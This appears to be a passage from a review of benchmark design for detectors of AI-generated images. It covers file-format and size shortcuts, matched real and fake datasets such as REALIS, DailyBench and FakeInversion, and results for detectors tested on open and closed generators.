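Even if a benchmark sends every generator the same prompt, a commercial service may change it before generating the image. Gushchin and colleagues kept their REALIS prompts to about 35–50 words, short enough for older models to read in full, and did not rewrite them for particular models, so that differences in prompt style would not be mistaken for differences between generators. A service that expands prompts automatically, as one of OpenAI's interfaces does, reintroduces this problem. Where the service returns the rewritten prompt, the researcher should save it with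 the original. Running the rewritten prompt through an open model as well would show how much of a difference in scores comes from the wording.

Refusals change the subject matter of the sample. Wang and colleagues removed sensitive prompts from Treasure's library before generating any images, which avoids failed requests but also excludes some of the content that moderators and journalists most need to check. Some of the remaining prompts could still trigger a filter. One asks for a named actress posed as the mother in a famous Depression-era photograph, and a RealWorldBench prompt puts a named singer in a kitchen. If one service refuses such requests and another accepts them, their samples will differ in content as well as in generator. A simple remedy is to log every refusal and drop that prompt and its matching photograph from the comparison for all generators. The refusal rate is also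 worth publishing, because a high rate means the remaining images cover a narrow range of subjects.

### Keeping the original file

The researcher should save each file exactly as the service delivers it, without taking a screenshot or re-saving it in an image editor. Treasure is an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Wang and colleagues ran the same detectors on Treasure and on AIGIBench, the 2025 suite from the previous section, and some generators appear in both. One detector, PLM, caught 99.0% of the FLUX.1-dev images in AIGIBench but 0.1% of those in Treasure. For the GAN StyleGAN3, the figures were 95.5% and 0.0%.

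The generators have the same names in both suites, so the cause is probably in the files or in how people made them. Treasure's FLUX.1-dev images came from a dataset that someone else had posted online, and its StyleGAN3 images came from the WildFake collection. Recompression is a likely explanation because it blurs the pixel patterns that PLM uses. Wang and colleagues found that JPEG compression and blur sharply reduced the accuracy of most detectors they tested.

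The original file should keep its provenance metadata, which helps to prove where the image came from. The copy used in the test should have no metadata, and neither should the photographs. Most detectors read only pixels, but a system that reads the whole file could otherwise score perfectly from the metadata alone.

Watermarks are harder to deal with because they change the pixels. Gushchin and colleagues discarded photographs with visible watermarks because a stock agency's logo would mark an image as real. A logo that a service adds to its output would mark an image as synthetic. Cropping out that logo is acceptable if the photographs get the same crop. An invisible watermark such as SynthID is harder to remove. If every image from a service carries the watermark and no photograph does, a detector trained on those images may learn to detect the watermark and then fail on an unmarked image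 from the same model.

Gushchin and colleagues warn that watermarking can weaken the traces of generation, or create new patterns that make detectors flag photographs as fake. They therefore include invisible watermarks among the 35 kinds of alteration they apply to both photographs and fakes. This tests whether a detector reacts to watermarks in general, but not whether it has learned one company's private mark.

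### Cost and terms of use

Jiang and colleagues attribute the small size of their commercial samples to limited access, collection costs and changing proprietary systems. The cost depends on the number of images requested, which can be far larger than the number kept. Filtering for quality and balance reduced REALIS's pool of generated images from about 8.4 million to 2.9 million. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 images would require requesting about 2,900. The REALIS filters were strict, and a designer with a small budget may prefer to keep ordinary failures, which also makes the sample more representative of what the service produces.

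The right to publish images in a paper may not cover distributing thousands of them as a dataset or training a detector on them. Terms of use also change, so the researcher should save a dated copy at the time of collection and check the current terms before release. If the terms forbid redistribution, the prompts, settings, dates and scores can still be public, but other researchers will not be able to run a new detector on the same images.

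### DailyBench: seven recent generators, two of them closed

DailyBench applies many of these steps to current models. Jiang and colleagues began with photographs from LAION-Aesthetics, a web collection with an automatic visual-appeal score for each image. They kept photographs with a score of at least 6 and a shorter side of at least 512 pixels. A vision-language model described each photograph, and a generator used the description as its prompt. The team discarded generated images that scored below 6 and included each remaining one in the test with its photograph. The photographs still averaged 512 × 512 pixels and the fakes 777 × 774, so a detector could use image size as a shortcut.

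FakeBench is the part of DailyBench with wholly generated images. Jiang and colleagues ran 17 detectors on it, including their own, FPD, using released weights and a threshold of 0.5. The drop from GenImage scores varied widely between detectors. The eight that scored 91–97% on GenImage scored between 54.5% (SAFE) and 79.8% (FPD) on FakeBench. The best detector from another group, DINO-Det, reached 76.5%. LOTA, which had the highest GenImage score at 98.5%, fell to 49.8%, no better than guessing. The detectors did even worse on a second part of DailyBench, which consists of local edits to photographs.

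The table gives the number of fakes from each generator, the mean balanced accuracy of the 17 detectors, and DINO-Det's balanced accuracy. The last column shows the widest 95% margin of error for fake recall at that sample size.

| Generator | Access | Fakes | Mean of 17 detectors | DINO-Det | Margin for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Open | 19,398 | 64.1% | 84.0% | ±0.7 points |
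| FLUX.1 | Open | 20,328 | 58.8% | 90.4% | ±0.7 |
| FLUX.2 | Open | 12,456 | 56.1% | 72.9% | ±0.9 |
| Qwen-Image | Open | 20,272 | 61.3% | 76.6% | ±0.7 |
| Z-Image | Open | 19,321 | 61.6% | 75.6% | ±0.7 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Closed | 245 | 57.2% | 62.0% | ±6.3 |
| GPT-Image 2 | Closed | 274 | 65.8% | 74.1% | ±5.9 |

The closed services supply 519 of the 92,294 fakes, or 0.6%, so they would barely affect a pooled score. Jiang and colleagues instead give the seven generators equal weight, so these 519 images and the photographs paired with them determine two sevenths of the headline figure.

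The margins come from the standard formula for a proportion:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

p is the share of fakes caught and n is the number of fakes. DINO-Det caught 29.4% of the 245 Nano Banana 2 images, which gives a margin of 5.7 points, or a plausible range of about 24% to 35%. Its balanced accuracy on Nano Banana 2 has a smaller margin, about 3.2 points, because it recognised nearly all of the photographs.

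Small samples affect the overall average much less than they affect comparisons on a single service. DINO-Det's average over the seven generators has a margin of error of only about 0.7 points, so FPD's lead of 3.3 points is larger than chance would explain. On Nano Banana 2, the two best detectors, OmniAID and Aligned, scored 72.4% and 71.0%, and the sample is too small to tell which is better. All the detectors classified the same images, so comparing their results image by image would be more precise than these separate margins suggest.

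A few hundred images are enough to reveal a complete failure. Three detectors, UniFD, FatFormer and ForgeLens, caught none of the 245 Nano Banana 2 images. If a detector's true recall were above 1.2%, it would have less than a 5% chance of missing all 245. Ranking detectors on one service requires more images, about 1,070 fakes for a margin of error of 3 points and 2,400 for 2 points. These sample sizes assume that the images are independent, so ten images from ten prompts give more information than ten from one. They also don't account for errors from a change of version or a poor choice of prompts.

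### Results for individual services

Giakoumoglou and colleagues report their main results on 33 generators as ROC-AUC. They compared each generator's images with five collections of photographs, one at a time, and averaged the five values. They tested seven off-the-shelf detectors and five they trained themselves, including FOX, their own design. Almost all the fakes in their training set (98.4%) came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed Google model, with a few from the editing model ICEdit and from GPT-Image-1.

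The table shows six closed services and three open models for comparison. B-Free is the strongest of the off-the-shelf detectors.

| Generator | Access | Fakes | Mean of 12 detectors | B-Free | FOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v5 | Closed | 1,000 | 0.888 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Midjourney v6.1 | Closed | 638 | 0.880 | 0.962 | 0.990 |
| Midjourney v7 | Closed | 1,000 | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.966 |
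| GPT-Image-1.5 | Closed | 1,000 | 0.739 | 0.668 | 0.949 |
| GPT-Image-2 | Closed | 474 | 0.679 | 0.730 | 0.907 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Closed | 386 | 0.785 | 0.967 | 0.973 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Open | 1,000 | 0.733 | 0.927 | 0.961 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Open | 1,000 | 0.747 | 0.896 | 0.950 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | Open | 1,000 | 0.486 | 0.445 | 0.536 |

Midjourney became somewhat harder to detect with each version, though not for every detector. The score of DINO-MAC, one of the retrained detectors, fell from 0.991 on v5 to 0.789 on v7, while PatchCraft's rose from 0.780 to 0.948. A high ROC-AUC also did not guarantee high accuracy at a fixed threshold. On GPT-Image-1.5, FOX had a ROC-AUC of 0.949 but an accuracy of 72.9% at a threshold of 0.5.

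GPT-Image-2 has the second-lowest mean score of the 33 generators tested by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, but the highest of the seven in DailyBench. The two studies used different photographs and metrics, and mostly different detectors. A few detectors that Giakoumoglou and colleagues did not test raised the DailyBench mean considerably. ForgeLens, SAFE and LTD scored 99.5%, 86.0% and 84.5% on GPT-Image-2, and between 48% and 63% on every other DailyBench generator. Something in the GPT-Image-2 files triggered these three detectors, but the scores alone cannot show whether it was a trace of the model or of the service's processing.

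Treasure's results are even more uneven. Wang and colleagues report fake recall at a threshold of 0.5, and PLM's was nearly always close to 0% or 100%. PLM caught 96–98% of the images from Midjourney v4, v5 and v6, but only 0.1% from v6.1 and 0.3% from v7. The drop coincides exactly with a change of source, since the images for the first three versions came from older collections and those for v6.1 and v7 came from Midjourney's own site. The 12 detectors of Giakoumoglou and colleagues had almost the same mean on v5 and v6.1, which also suggests that the files, not the minor version update, caused much of the drop.

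### Are closed services harder to detect?

A closed service in a benchmark is usually also recent, and its images are usually missing from the detectors' training data. A low score could be due to the service being closed, its recency or the missing training data, so it is not enough to establish the common claim that closed services are harder to detect than open models.

RealWorldBench helps to separate them. Lee and colleagues trained the same detector, a linear classifier on top of the fixed vision model PE-Core, on four sets of images. They tested each version on 28 generators, which they describe as recent, although the list starts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 2022. Twelve of the generators are open, meaning that their weights are public, and 16 are closed. The table gives the mean fake recall for each group and the share of photographs that the detector recognised as real.

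| Training data | Images | Open generators | Closed generators | Photographs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGIBench (ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 288,000 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 65.6% |
| Sample of OpenFake | 50,000 | 89.4% | 99.1% | 29.7% |
| "Universal" set of 28 sources | 50,000 | 98.8% | 92.6% | 96.8% |
| "Curated" set of 8 sources | 10,000 | 98.9% | 91.0% | 98.3% |

The closed services were harder for two detectors and easier for the other two. All four detectors used the same vision model and were tested on the same images, so the difference must come from their training data. OpenFake contains images from many closed services, and the detector trained on it caught nearly all the closed-service images. It did worst on Janus 7B, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL-Turbo, which are all open models. The universal and curated sets include images from only one closed service, Midjourney,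 and the detectors trained on them lost six to eight points on the closed group.

The recall figures are not comparable between rows, because the OpenFake detector wrongly flagged 70% of the photographs and the curated detector under 2%. Within a row, the comparison between open and closed is fair because both groups have the same threshold. Most of the curated detector's shortfall comes from Ideogram, Halfmoon, Seedream 3 and Frames, where its recall is between 72% and 81%. Its recall on the other 12 closed services averages 96%.

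A generator's recency has some effect on detection, separate from whether it is closed. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues averaged only the generators released after December 2024, DINO-MAC's mean fell from 0.915 on all 33 generators to 0.856 on these 14, and FOX's fell from 0.961 to 0.934. The mean for a retrained version of the older detector SPAI did not change. The newer group includes both open and closed models, and the hardest for FOX by far was the open FLUX.2-klein-9B.

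An experiment in DailyBench suggests that training on images from a recent open model, Qwen-Image, can help detectors recognize images from closed ones. Jiang and colleagues retrained the detectors on photographs and images from Qwen-Image instead of Stable Diffusion 1.4. FPD's average over the seven FakeBench generators rose from 79.8% to 96.0%. To reach that figure, it must have averaged at least 86% on the two closed models, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2, even if it scored 100% on all five open ones. It had averaged 67% on the two before retraining, and the new training set contained no images from either.

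Some of that gain may have come from the new training photographs looking more like DailyBench's. The retrained detectors did worse on images from the web, where FPD's average fell from 93.5% to 85.0% and B-Free's from 88.6% to 54.5%. Adding a few examples from the target generator is a more direct remedy. When Wang and colleagues gave their detector a few images from each new generator in turn, its accuracy rose from 71.6% to 88.1% on GPT-4o and from 83.5% to 94.8% on the open model SDXL.

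REALIS comes closest to a controlled comparison of open and closed generators. Gushchin and colleagues put their nine closed services only in the hardest test set, so no detector trained on REALIS had seen images from any of them. Open and closed generators in that set were about equally hard to detect (see the previous section). In both DailyBench and the 33-generator test, an open FLUX.2 model had the lowest mean.

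There is little evidence that being closed makes a generator's images hard to detect. A benchmark can avoid assuming an answer by pairing each closed service with an open model from about the same date and stating whether each detector's training data included images from either.

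## Experiments that match real and fake images in format, size and content

Some of the odd results so far may come from the image files rather than the generators. The detector PLM, for example, caught 99% of the FLUX.1-dev images in one collection and almost none in another. Researchers can test this by changing one property of a dataset, such as its file format, and rerunning the detector.

### Compression and size in GenImage

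*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) matched the real and fake images in GenImage, which combines ImageNet photographs with fakes from eight generators. The photographs are JPEG files of many sizes. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, and a quality setting of up to 100 controls how much it keeps. Most of the photographs have a quality of 96. The fakes are PNG files, which discard nothing, and they come in only four sizes. Midjourney's are 1024 × 1024 pixels, those from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong are 512 × 512, those from GLIDE, ADM and VQDM are 256 × 256, and BigGAN's are 128 × 128. A program could sort the whole collection correctly by file type alone.

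GenImage is a typical case. In all six detection datasets that Grommelt and colleagues examined, most or all of the photographs had been JPEG-compressed and the fakes had not. ForenSynths stores its photographs as PNG files, but PNG preserves the marks that earlier compression left in the pixels.

The team trained a separate detector on each generator's share of GenImage, using the standard ResNet-50 network from the original study, and then compressed the fake test images as JPEGs. Accuracy dropped sharply even at a quality of 95. Nearly all the images the detectors labelled fake were still fake, but they missed most of the compressed fakes. The detectors may have learned to treat JPEG traces as a sign of a real image, or compression may have removed the traces of generation they relied on.

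To separate the two, Grommelt and colleagues compressed photographs instead. They tested the detector trained on Midjourney images on real faces from the FFHQ collection, which were stored as uncompressed 1024 × 1024 PNG files. The detector classified 80.45% of the uncompressed photographs as real. That share rose to 94.84% after JPEG compression at quality 95, 98.93% at quality 90 and 100% at quality 60.

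A photograph contains no traces of generation for compression to erase, so a detector that relied only on such traces would classify it the same way at every quality setting. This detector's classifications changed, so it must have used compression itself as evidence. It could have learned to use either the faint block patterns that JPEG adds or the loss of fine detail, and the control does not show which.

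A detector can infer an image's original size from its pixels, even if it never reads the file's dimensions. ResNet-50 shrinks every input to 224 × 224 pixels. A typical ImageNet photograph measures about 450 × 450 and loses half its width, while a 256 × 256 GLIDE image hardly shrinks. The detector can then separate real from fake images by the strength of the resizing traces. Cropping instead of resizing helps only partly, because an object in a large picture fills more of the crop.

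If a detector relies on size, it should do worst on photographs the same size as the fakes it trained on. Grommelt and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs grouped by size. They used detectors they had retrained on images with matched compression, because the original detectors recognised nearly every photograph by its JPEG traces, whatever its size. The BigGAN detector recognised most photographs but did worse on those with one side of 100 to 150 pixels. The ADM detector did worse around 256 pixels, and the Midjourney detector on large photographs. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend, probably because most ImageNet photographs are about the same size as its fakes. Some size ranges held very few photographs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one value.

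### What happened when the team removed both differences

To remove the difference in compression, Grommelt and colleagues trained only on photographs with a quality of 96 and compressed an equal number of fakes to the same quality. This raised accuracy on compressed test images, averaged over every pairing of training and test generator, from 53.9% to 67.2% at quality 95 and from 50.6% to 55.1% at quality 60. The new BigGAN detector kept nearly all its accuracy down to quality 60, whereas the old one had classified every image as real at quality 95.

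To match image sizes, they kept only photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side and paired them with the 512 × 512 fakes, with equal numbers of each from every ImageNet class. They cropped all training images to 450 × 450 before shrinking them, so both classes went through the same amount of resizing. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000.

Even so, average accuracy across the eight generators rose 11.06 points, from 71.68% to 82.74%. Swin-T, a transformer network, gained 11.74 points and reached 85.83%. The averages cover only the three training subsets with 512 × 512 fakes, because the other generators' image sizes left too few matching photographs. Most of the gain probably came from matching size, since matching compression alone had improved accuracy across generators only slightly. But matching size also changed the cropping and the mix of classes, so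 the experiment does not isolate the effect of size as well as the face photographs isolate the effect of compression.

However, accuracy fell on test subsets whose fakes were the same size as the training fakes. For example, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images lost about 7 points on Wukong images, so their earlier near-perfect scores on Wukong had come partly from the shared size.

Matching compression produced a small gain, which surprised Grommelt and colleagues. All of GenImage's subsets share the format difference, so a detector that exploits it should do well on every subset, and removing the difference should reduce performance. The team offers two explanations. A detector without the shortcut may have to learn more robust traces of generation, which survive resizing as well as compression. Alternatively, diffusion models trained on JPEG images may reproduce JPEG traces in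 their output. The original detectors would then have learned to tell real compression from one model's version of it, which transfers badly to other models.

### Matching the files

Given these experiments, the simplest remedy for the format shortcut is to estimate the JPEG quality of the photographs, keep those near one value, and save the fakes at that value. Two later studies ran published detectors on versions of GenImage treated this way. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, compressed the fakes to quality 96. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, used a quality close to that of the photographs on a smaller sample of 5,000 photographs and 5,000 fakes. Five detectors appear in both studies, and each one's average accuracy differs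 by at most 1.4 percentage points between them. The averages range from about 51% for NPR, which examines relations between neighbouring pixels, to about 75% for C2P-CLIP. The close agreement suggests that other teams can reproduce the treatment reliably.

The detector SAFE scored above 90% on the ordinary GenImage in the DailyBench tests, but 50.3%, no better than guessing, on Chen and colleagues' version with compressed fakes. SAFE relies on fine pixel detail, so compression may have destroyed real evidence of fakery as well as a shortcut. Either way, its high score depended on the fakes being uncompressed.

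A popular alternative is to compress training images at random, which developers already do to make detectors more robust. Grommelt and colleagues argue that this only weakens the shortcut, because the two classes' quality settings overlap more but still differ. It also means the photographs have been JPEG-compressed twice and the fakes only once, and the second compression leaves its own traces. Synthbuster instead uses photographs that have never been JPEG files, combining 1,000 camera originals from the RAISE collection with lossless fakes. This approach removes the format shortcut but rules out almost every photograph on the web.

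Matching the format of real and fake images leaves other differences between them. In *Time Step Generating*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) selected three GenImage subsets by JPEG quality and reported that their detector was highly accurate on all three. But each generator (GLIDE, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Midjourney) produces images of one fixed size, and the detector resizes every input to 256 × 256, so it could still have used traces of resizing to tell real images from fake ones.

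GenImage's real and fake images also differ in style. Its Stable Diffusion images come from a model trained on LAION, a large collection of web pictures, while its photographs come from ImageNet. Grommelt and colleagues warn that a detector may learn to tell the two collections apart. They propose using the generator's training photographs as the real class. This is possible for some open models, but companies seldom disclose what their commercial models trained on.

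### Matching the subjects

Guillaro and colleagues tested detectors on two existing test sets, each with fakes from DALL-E 3 and SDXL. One set took its photographs from RAISE and the other from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and the fakes in each set were based on that set's photographs. When the source changed, the detector RINE's scores on the DALL-E 3 images shifted from one side of the threshold to the other. FatFormer and the detector of Ojha and colleagues were also inconsistent. RAISE and COCO differ in file history as well as subject, so content alone may not explain the shift, but the test shows that a detector's score on a given generator also depends on the photographs used.

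One way to match the subjects of real and fake images is to generate each fake from a caption of a real photograph in the test, as DailyBench does. A detector then cannot succeed by learning, for example, that dragons are fake and kitchens are real. But a caption records only part of a picture. The real and fake images can still differ in framing, lighting, colour, size and file format, and in the polished look that many generators give their images.

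Captioning needs a photograph to start from, so it cannot help with fakes that already exist. For *FakeInversion*, Cazenavette, Sud and colleagues (2024) instead ran a reverse image search on each fake and used a visually and thematically similar picture it found on the web as the real counterpart. To keep generated pictures out of the real class, they accepted only matches from pages created before January 1, 2021, when the public had not yet seen OpenAI's first DALL-E. The real class could include digital art and photographs edited in Photoshop. They resized every image to 256 pixels on its shorter side and saved it in a lossless format, so that neither image size nor file type could reveal the class.

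To measure the effect, they kept the fakes fixed and changed only the real images. They tested two versions of Ojha and colleagues' detector, trained on different data. For each version, they set the threshold so that it caught 80% of one generator's fakes, then counted how many real images it wrongly flagged. Random guessing would also flag 80% of the real images.

| Generator | Trained on ProGAN, real images from LAION | Trained on ProGAN, matched real images | Trained on Stable Diffusion, real images from LAION | Trained on Stable Diffusion, matched real images |
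|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 23.3% | 45.7% | 4.3% | 40.6% |
| DALL-E 3 | 79.4% | 92.0% | 36.0% | 79.5% |
| Imagen | 40.6% | 62.0% | 36.0% | 72.0% |
| Kandinsky 2 | 65.5% | 85.7% | 18.9% | 68.6% |
| SDXL | 68.9% | 87.4% | 10.6% | 55.1% |

False positives rose in every comparison, and the rise was larger for the version trained on Stable Diffusion. Its training photographs had also come from LAION, so the LAION test partly used pictures like those it had trained on. For Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, Cazenavette and colleagues could also test on WebLI, Imagen's training collection. The two versions flagged 55.9% and 66.4% of the WebLI images as fake, closer to the results with matched images than to those with LAION. This supports their claim that random web pictures make a test too easy.

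Reverse search has other weaknesses. Guillaro and colleagues point out that the real images all predate 2021, so the test omits newer cameras, phones and editing styles. Their results also suggest that detectors can still use a low-level shortcut. NPR reached 87.0% balanced accuracy on the FakeInversion images, but 50.7% on the recompressed GenImage and 49.9% on a set of images from X. LaDeDa scored 84.7% on FakeInversion, but 50.2% and 55.1% on the other two sets, respectively. Guillaro and colleagues suspect that such detectors exploit some bias in the one dataset where they succeed. Matching by theme cannot prevent that, because a web image saved in a lossless format still carries traces of its earlier compression.

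### Making the fakes out of the photographs

Real and fake images can match more closely if each fake is a copy of a photograph. The version that takes the least compute is the autoencoder copy from *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, which involves no denoising steps and keeps the original's subject, framing and dimensions. A detector trained on such pairs should also recognise images made from a prompt, since the same decoder produces them. Consistent with this, *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* found that the copies and the generator's own images have similar frequency patterns.

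The researchers compared their detector with DMID, which had been trained on the same photographs but on 256 × 256 fakes made from captions. During training, DMID's software cut a random piece from each image and resized it to 256 × 256. Pieces of the fakes were therefore never shrunk, while pieces of the many larger photographs could be. The researchers then resized 500 photographs and 500 Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, all originally 512 × 512, to between 128 and 1024 pixels. DMID's scores for the fakes collapsed when the images were shrunk only a little, and its scores for photographs rose towards "fake" when they were enlarged. The scores of the detector trained on copies changed much less, though it too struggled when images were shrunk a great deal.

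Detectors also learn more per image from matched pairs. With 1,000 photographs and 1,000 fakes, a detector trained on matched copies caught 83.4% of test fakes at a 5% false positive rate, while one trained with DMID's method caught 46.5%. With 100,000 of each, the rates were 99.7% and 95.8%.

Another experiment trained a detector without photographs. Its "real" class was 100,000 abstract images drawn by short graphics programs, and its fakes were autoencoder copies of those images. The detector caught more than 98% of the unaltered images in each of six latent diffusion and Midjourney test sets. It also wrongly flagged 15% of photographs, compared with well under 1% for a detector trained on photographs and their copies. So a detector can learn the decoder's traces from almost any subject, but it needs photographs to learn what normal photographs look like.

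The abstract images also helped with the WebP shortcut, which arises because copies do not inherit the WebP traces of the original photographs. The abstract images had no such traces, and the detector trained on them was much more robust to WebP compression.

#### Regenerating the image

Guillaro and colleagues trained their detector, B-Free, on copies of real photographs that had gone through the diffusion steps as well as the decoder. They made the copies from 51,517 COCO photographs with the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which repaints a marked area of a picture. When nothing is marked, the model regenerates the whole image with the same content. In other copies, they used the model to replace one object with another, and they sometimes restored the original background afterwards. They made six fakes per photograph and trained on equal numbers of real and fake images.

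Researchers trained versions of the same network on fakes matched to real images in different ways, then averaged the results over ten test sets covering seven generators and three social networks.

| How the training fakes relate to the photographs | ROC-AUC | Balanced accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from a text description | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Copied through the autoencoder | 0.946 | 80.7% |
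| Regenerated with diffusion steps | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| Regenerated, plus copies with replaced objects | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| As above, with more varied replacements and further alterations | 0.993 | 96.4% |

Moving from text descriptions to copies raised balanced accuracy by about 19 points but ROC-AUC by only 0.011. Closer matching therefore seems to have improved where scores fall relative to the threshold far more than how they rank images. The diffusion steps added little on their own, although Guillaro and colleagues found that they left traces at lower frequencies than the autoencoder did.

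Regeneration keeps the subject and size of the real image, but it relies on a single generator. Guillaro and colleagues expect their detector to fail on future models that build images in a completely different way. Chen and colleagues add that repainting can change the central object, so the content no longer matches exactly, and that neither B-Free nor the autoencoder method aligns the file format, so a detector could still use JPEG compression to tell real images from fake ones.

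#### Aligning pixels and frequencies

Chen and colleagues found this shortcut in the copies. JPEG compression removes fine detail from photographs, and an autoencoder puts some back, so a copy contains more high-frequency detail than its original. SAFE flagged 93% of plain autoencoder copies, although a person could not tell them from the photographs. Its detection rate fell sharply when the researchers deleted a small band of the highest frequencies.

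Their method, Dual Data Alignment, has three steps:

1. Pass the photograph through an autoencoder to get a copy.
2. Split both images into frequencies and replace the copy's highest frequencies with the photograph's.
3. Blend the result with the photograph, pixel by pixel: x_mix = r · x_real + (1 − r) · x_syn, where r is a random share between 0 and a chosen maximum.

The blended image is still labeled fake in training because part of it carries the decoder's traces. With the same network and settings, training on the aligned copies instead of plain ones raised average accuracy on the recompressed GenImage from 86.2% to 95.5%.

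Chen and colleagues also built a test, DDA-COCO, from COCO photographs and copies made by five Stable Diffusion autoencoders, with the frequencies aligned. Five of the eight published detectors they compared called nearly all of these copies real. SAFE caught 0.5% of them, AIDE 1.2% and FatFormer 3.3%, while NPR caught 28.1% and DRCT 30.4%. The detector from *Aligned Datasets*, trained on autoencoder copies, caught 86.6%, and Chen and colleagues' own detector caught 94.3%. The low scores don't prove, as they claim, that the older detectors relied on biases in format, content or size, because high frequencies also carry true traces of generation, and replacing them removes that evidence along with the biases. Most of the older detectors were also trained on fully generated images and never on copies, so the test was bound to favour a detector trained on images made the same way.

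Better matching does not widen the range of traces that a detector learns. On the recompressed GenImage, the detector from *Aligned Datasets* scored above 97% on Midjourney, both Stable Diffusion versions and Wukong, but 52.4% on ADM and 50.6% on BigGAN. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, call this "artifact bias". They made a second set of matched fakes by shrinking photographs and restoring them with SRGAN, a GAN that enlarges images. Detectors trained on autoencoder copies did better on diffusion images, and those trained on SRGAN copies did better on GAN images. Mixing the two sets did not combine these advantages, so the team trained one detector on each set and then a small network to merge the two detectors.

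Copies of real photographs made with an autoencoder are better for training detectors than for testing them. People don't make fakes this way, and a high score on copies shows only that a detector recognises a decoder's output. A test of wholly generated images has to match them with real ones through captions or image search.

### REALIS: matching at the scale of millions

REALIS, the September 2026 dataset from Gushchin and colleagues, uses captions and filters to control what the captions leave out. The team started with 13 million candidate photographs and removed duplicates, collages, very small or very elongated images, and images with watermarks or a lot of text. They also set minimum scores for technical quality and visual appeal, based on the fakes in earlier benchmarks, so that the photographs would not be systematically sharper or more attractive than the generated images. About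 2.9 million photographs (22%) remained.

A vision-language model described each photograph in detail, and a language model shortened the description to a prompt. The language model was instructed to begin with the kind of image, the number of objects and how they relate, to copy any visible text exactly, and to invent nothing. If the prompt was too long, the model dropped the least important details first. Each prompt went to three or four generators picked at random from the set.

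The team then filtered photographs and fakes together, reasoning that a detector could use any property more common in one class than the other as a shortcut. They took limits for brightness, complexity, frequency content and quality from the photographs and applied them to both classes. Shared limits exclude extreme images, but the two classes can still be distributed differently within those limits. The team also used a vision-language model to discard failed generations, a filter that applied only to the fakes.

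REALIS also splits its training, validation and test data by prompt, so a photograph and all the fakes made from its description stay in the same set. With an image-by-image split, similar fakes of the same scene from different generators might have ended up in both the training and test sets, and a detector could have scored higher by remembering the scene.

For the hardest test set, REALIS-Expert, Gushchin and colleagues also used density matching. They reduced each image to 12 numbers that summarise its content, detected objects, type and visual quality, then estimated the density of photographs and of fakes among its nearest neighbours. They kept an image only if the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities lay between −0.5 and 0.5, so that neither class was more than about 1.6 times as common as the other. About 12% of the pool passed. On these images, a classifier that saw only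 the 12 numbers could do little better than guess.

Density matching lowered the mean ROC-AUC of published detectors only from 0.826 to 0.809. Keeping only the hardest generators then lowered it to 0.723, and a stricter quality check brought it to 0.716. The choice of generators therefore accounts for 0.086 of the total fall of 0.110. Captions and shared filters had already removed the crude differences before density matching, so its small effect does not show that matching content is useless. The 12 numbers also hold little information about the low-level traces that most detectors use. Gushchin and colleagues acknowledge that such traces may still separate real and fake images.

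They chose not to make the set harder by selecting images that current detectors get wrong. The test would then be based on the weaknesses of those detectors, so comparing them with a future detector that has different weaknesses would be unfair.

A second analysis compared how much the generator and the subject of an image affected detection. The team averaged the results of 16 detectors on seven open-weight generators and sorted the images into content categories. Mean ROC-AUC varied by about 0.31 between generators but by only 0.05 between content categories.

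This is consistent with the large effect that Cazenavette and colleagues found. The REALIS comparison always set fakes against photographs from the same category, so it measures whether some subjects are harder for detectors than others. Cazenavette and colleagues measured what happens when the photographs and fakes show different subjects or styles. A benchmark can therefore cover a modest range of subjects without much harm, as long as its photographs and fakes cover the same range.

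### Does matching make a test artificial?

A fair objection to matched tests is that they discard evidence a moderator could use. Real and fake images online differ in format and subject. People generate some kinds of picture much more often than others, and a file straight from a generator rarely resembles one straight from a phone. If most fakes on a platform are 1024 × 1024 PNG files, a detector that uses this pattern will catch more of them, and its score on a matched test will understate its value on that platform.

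A matched test measures whether a detector recognises generation itself, while an unmatched one measures how well it does on a particular stream of images, with whatever cues that stream happens to contain. Those cues are fragile. Saving the images once as JPEGs at quality 95 was enough to bring the original GenImage detectors down to 53.9% on average, and a forger can easily do the same. Relying on subject or style can also be unfair. Cazenavette and colleagues note that a detector can do better on a test with COCO photographs and DALL-E 3 fakes by scoring digital art as fake, which would lead to false accusations against human artists.

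There is also evidence that training on matched data helps detectors on unmatched images. On Chameleon, a collection of real and generated images from the internet, Chen and colleagues' detector scored 62.8% after training on plain autoencoder copies and 74.3% after training on aligned ones. On images from Facebook, Reddit and Twitter, the gain was 2.5 to 4.9 points. These gains come from matching the training data, so they do not show that a matched test predicts performance on any particular platform.

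A benchmark can report both kinds of result without generating more images. As Cazenavette and colleagues did, its builders can score the same fakes once against matched real images and once against a sample of the photographs that the detector's users receive. If the fakes and the threshold stay fixed, any difference in false positives must come from the real images. For DALL-E 2, the detector trained on Stable Diffusion flagged 4.3% of one set of real images and 40.6% of the other.

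## Experiments with generators kept out of training

Matching real and fake images removes shortcuts, but only a test with held-out generators can show whether a detector recognises images from a model it has never seen. *Synthetic Image Verification in the Era of Generative AI* (2024) reports that detectors handle a new model well as long as its architecture is similar to that of older ones. A held-out test is therefore weak if the training set still includes images from a generator with a similar architecture.

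### Training on one generator

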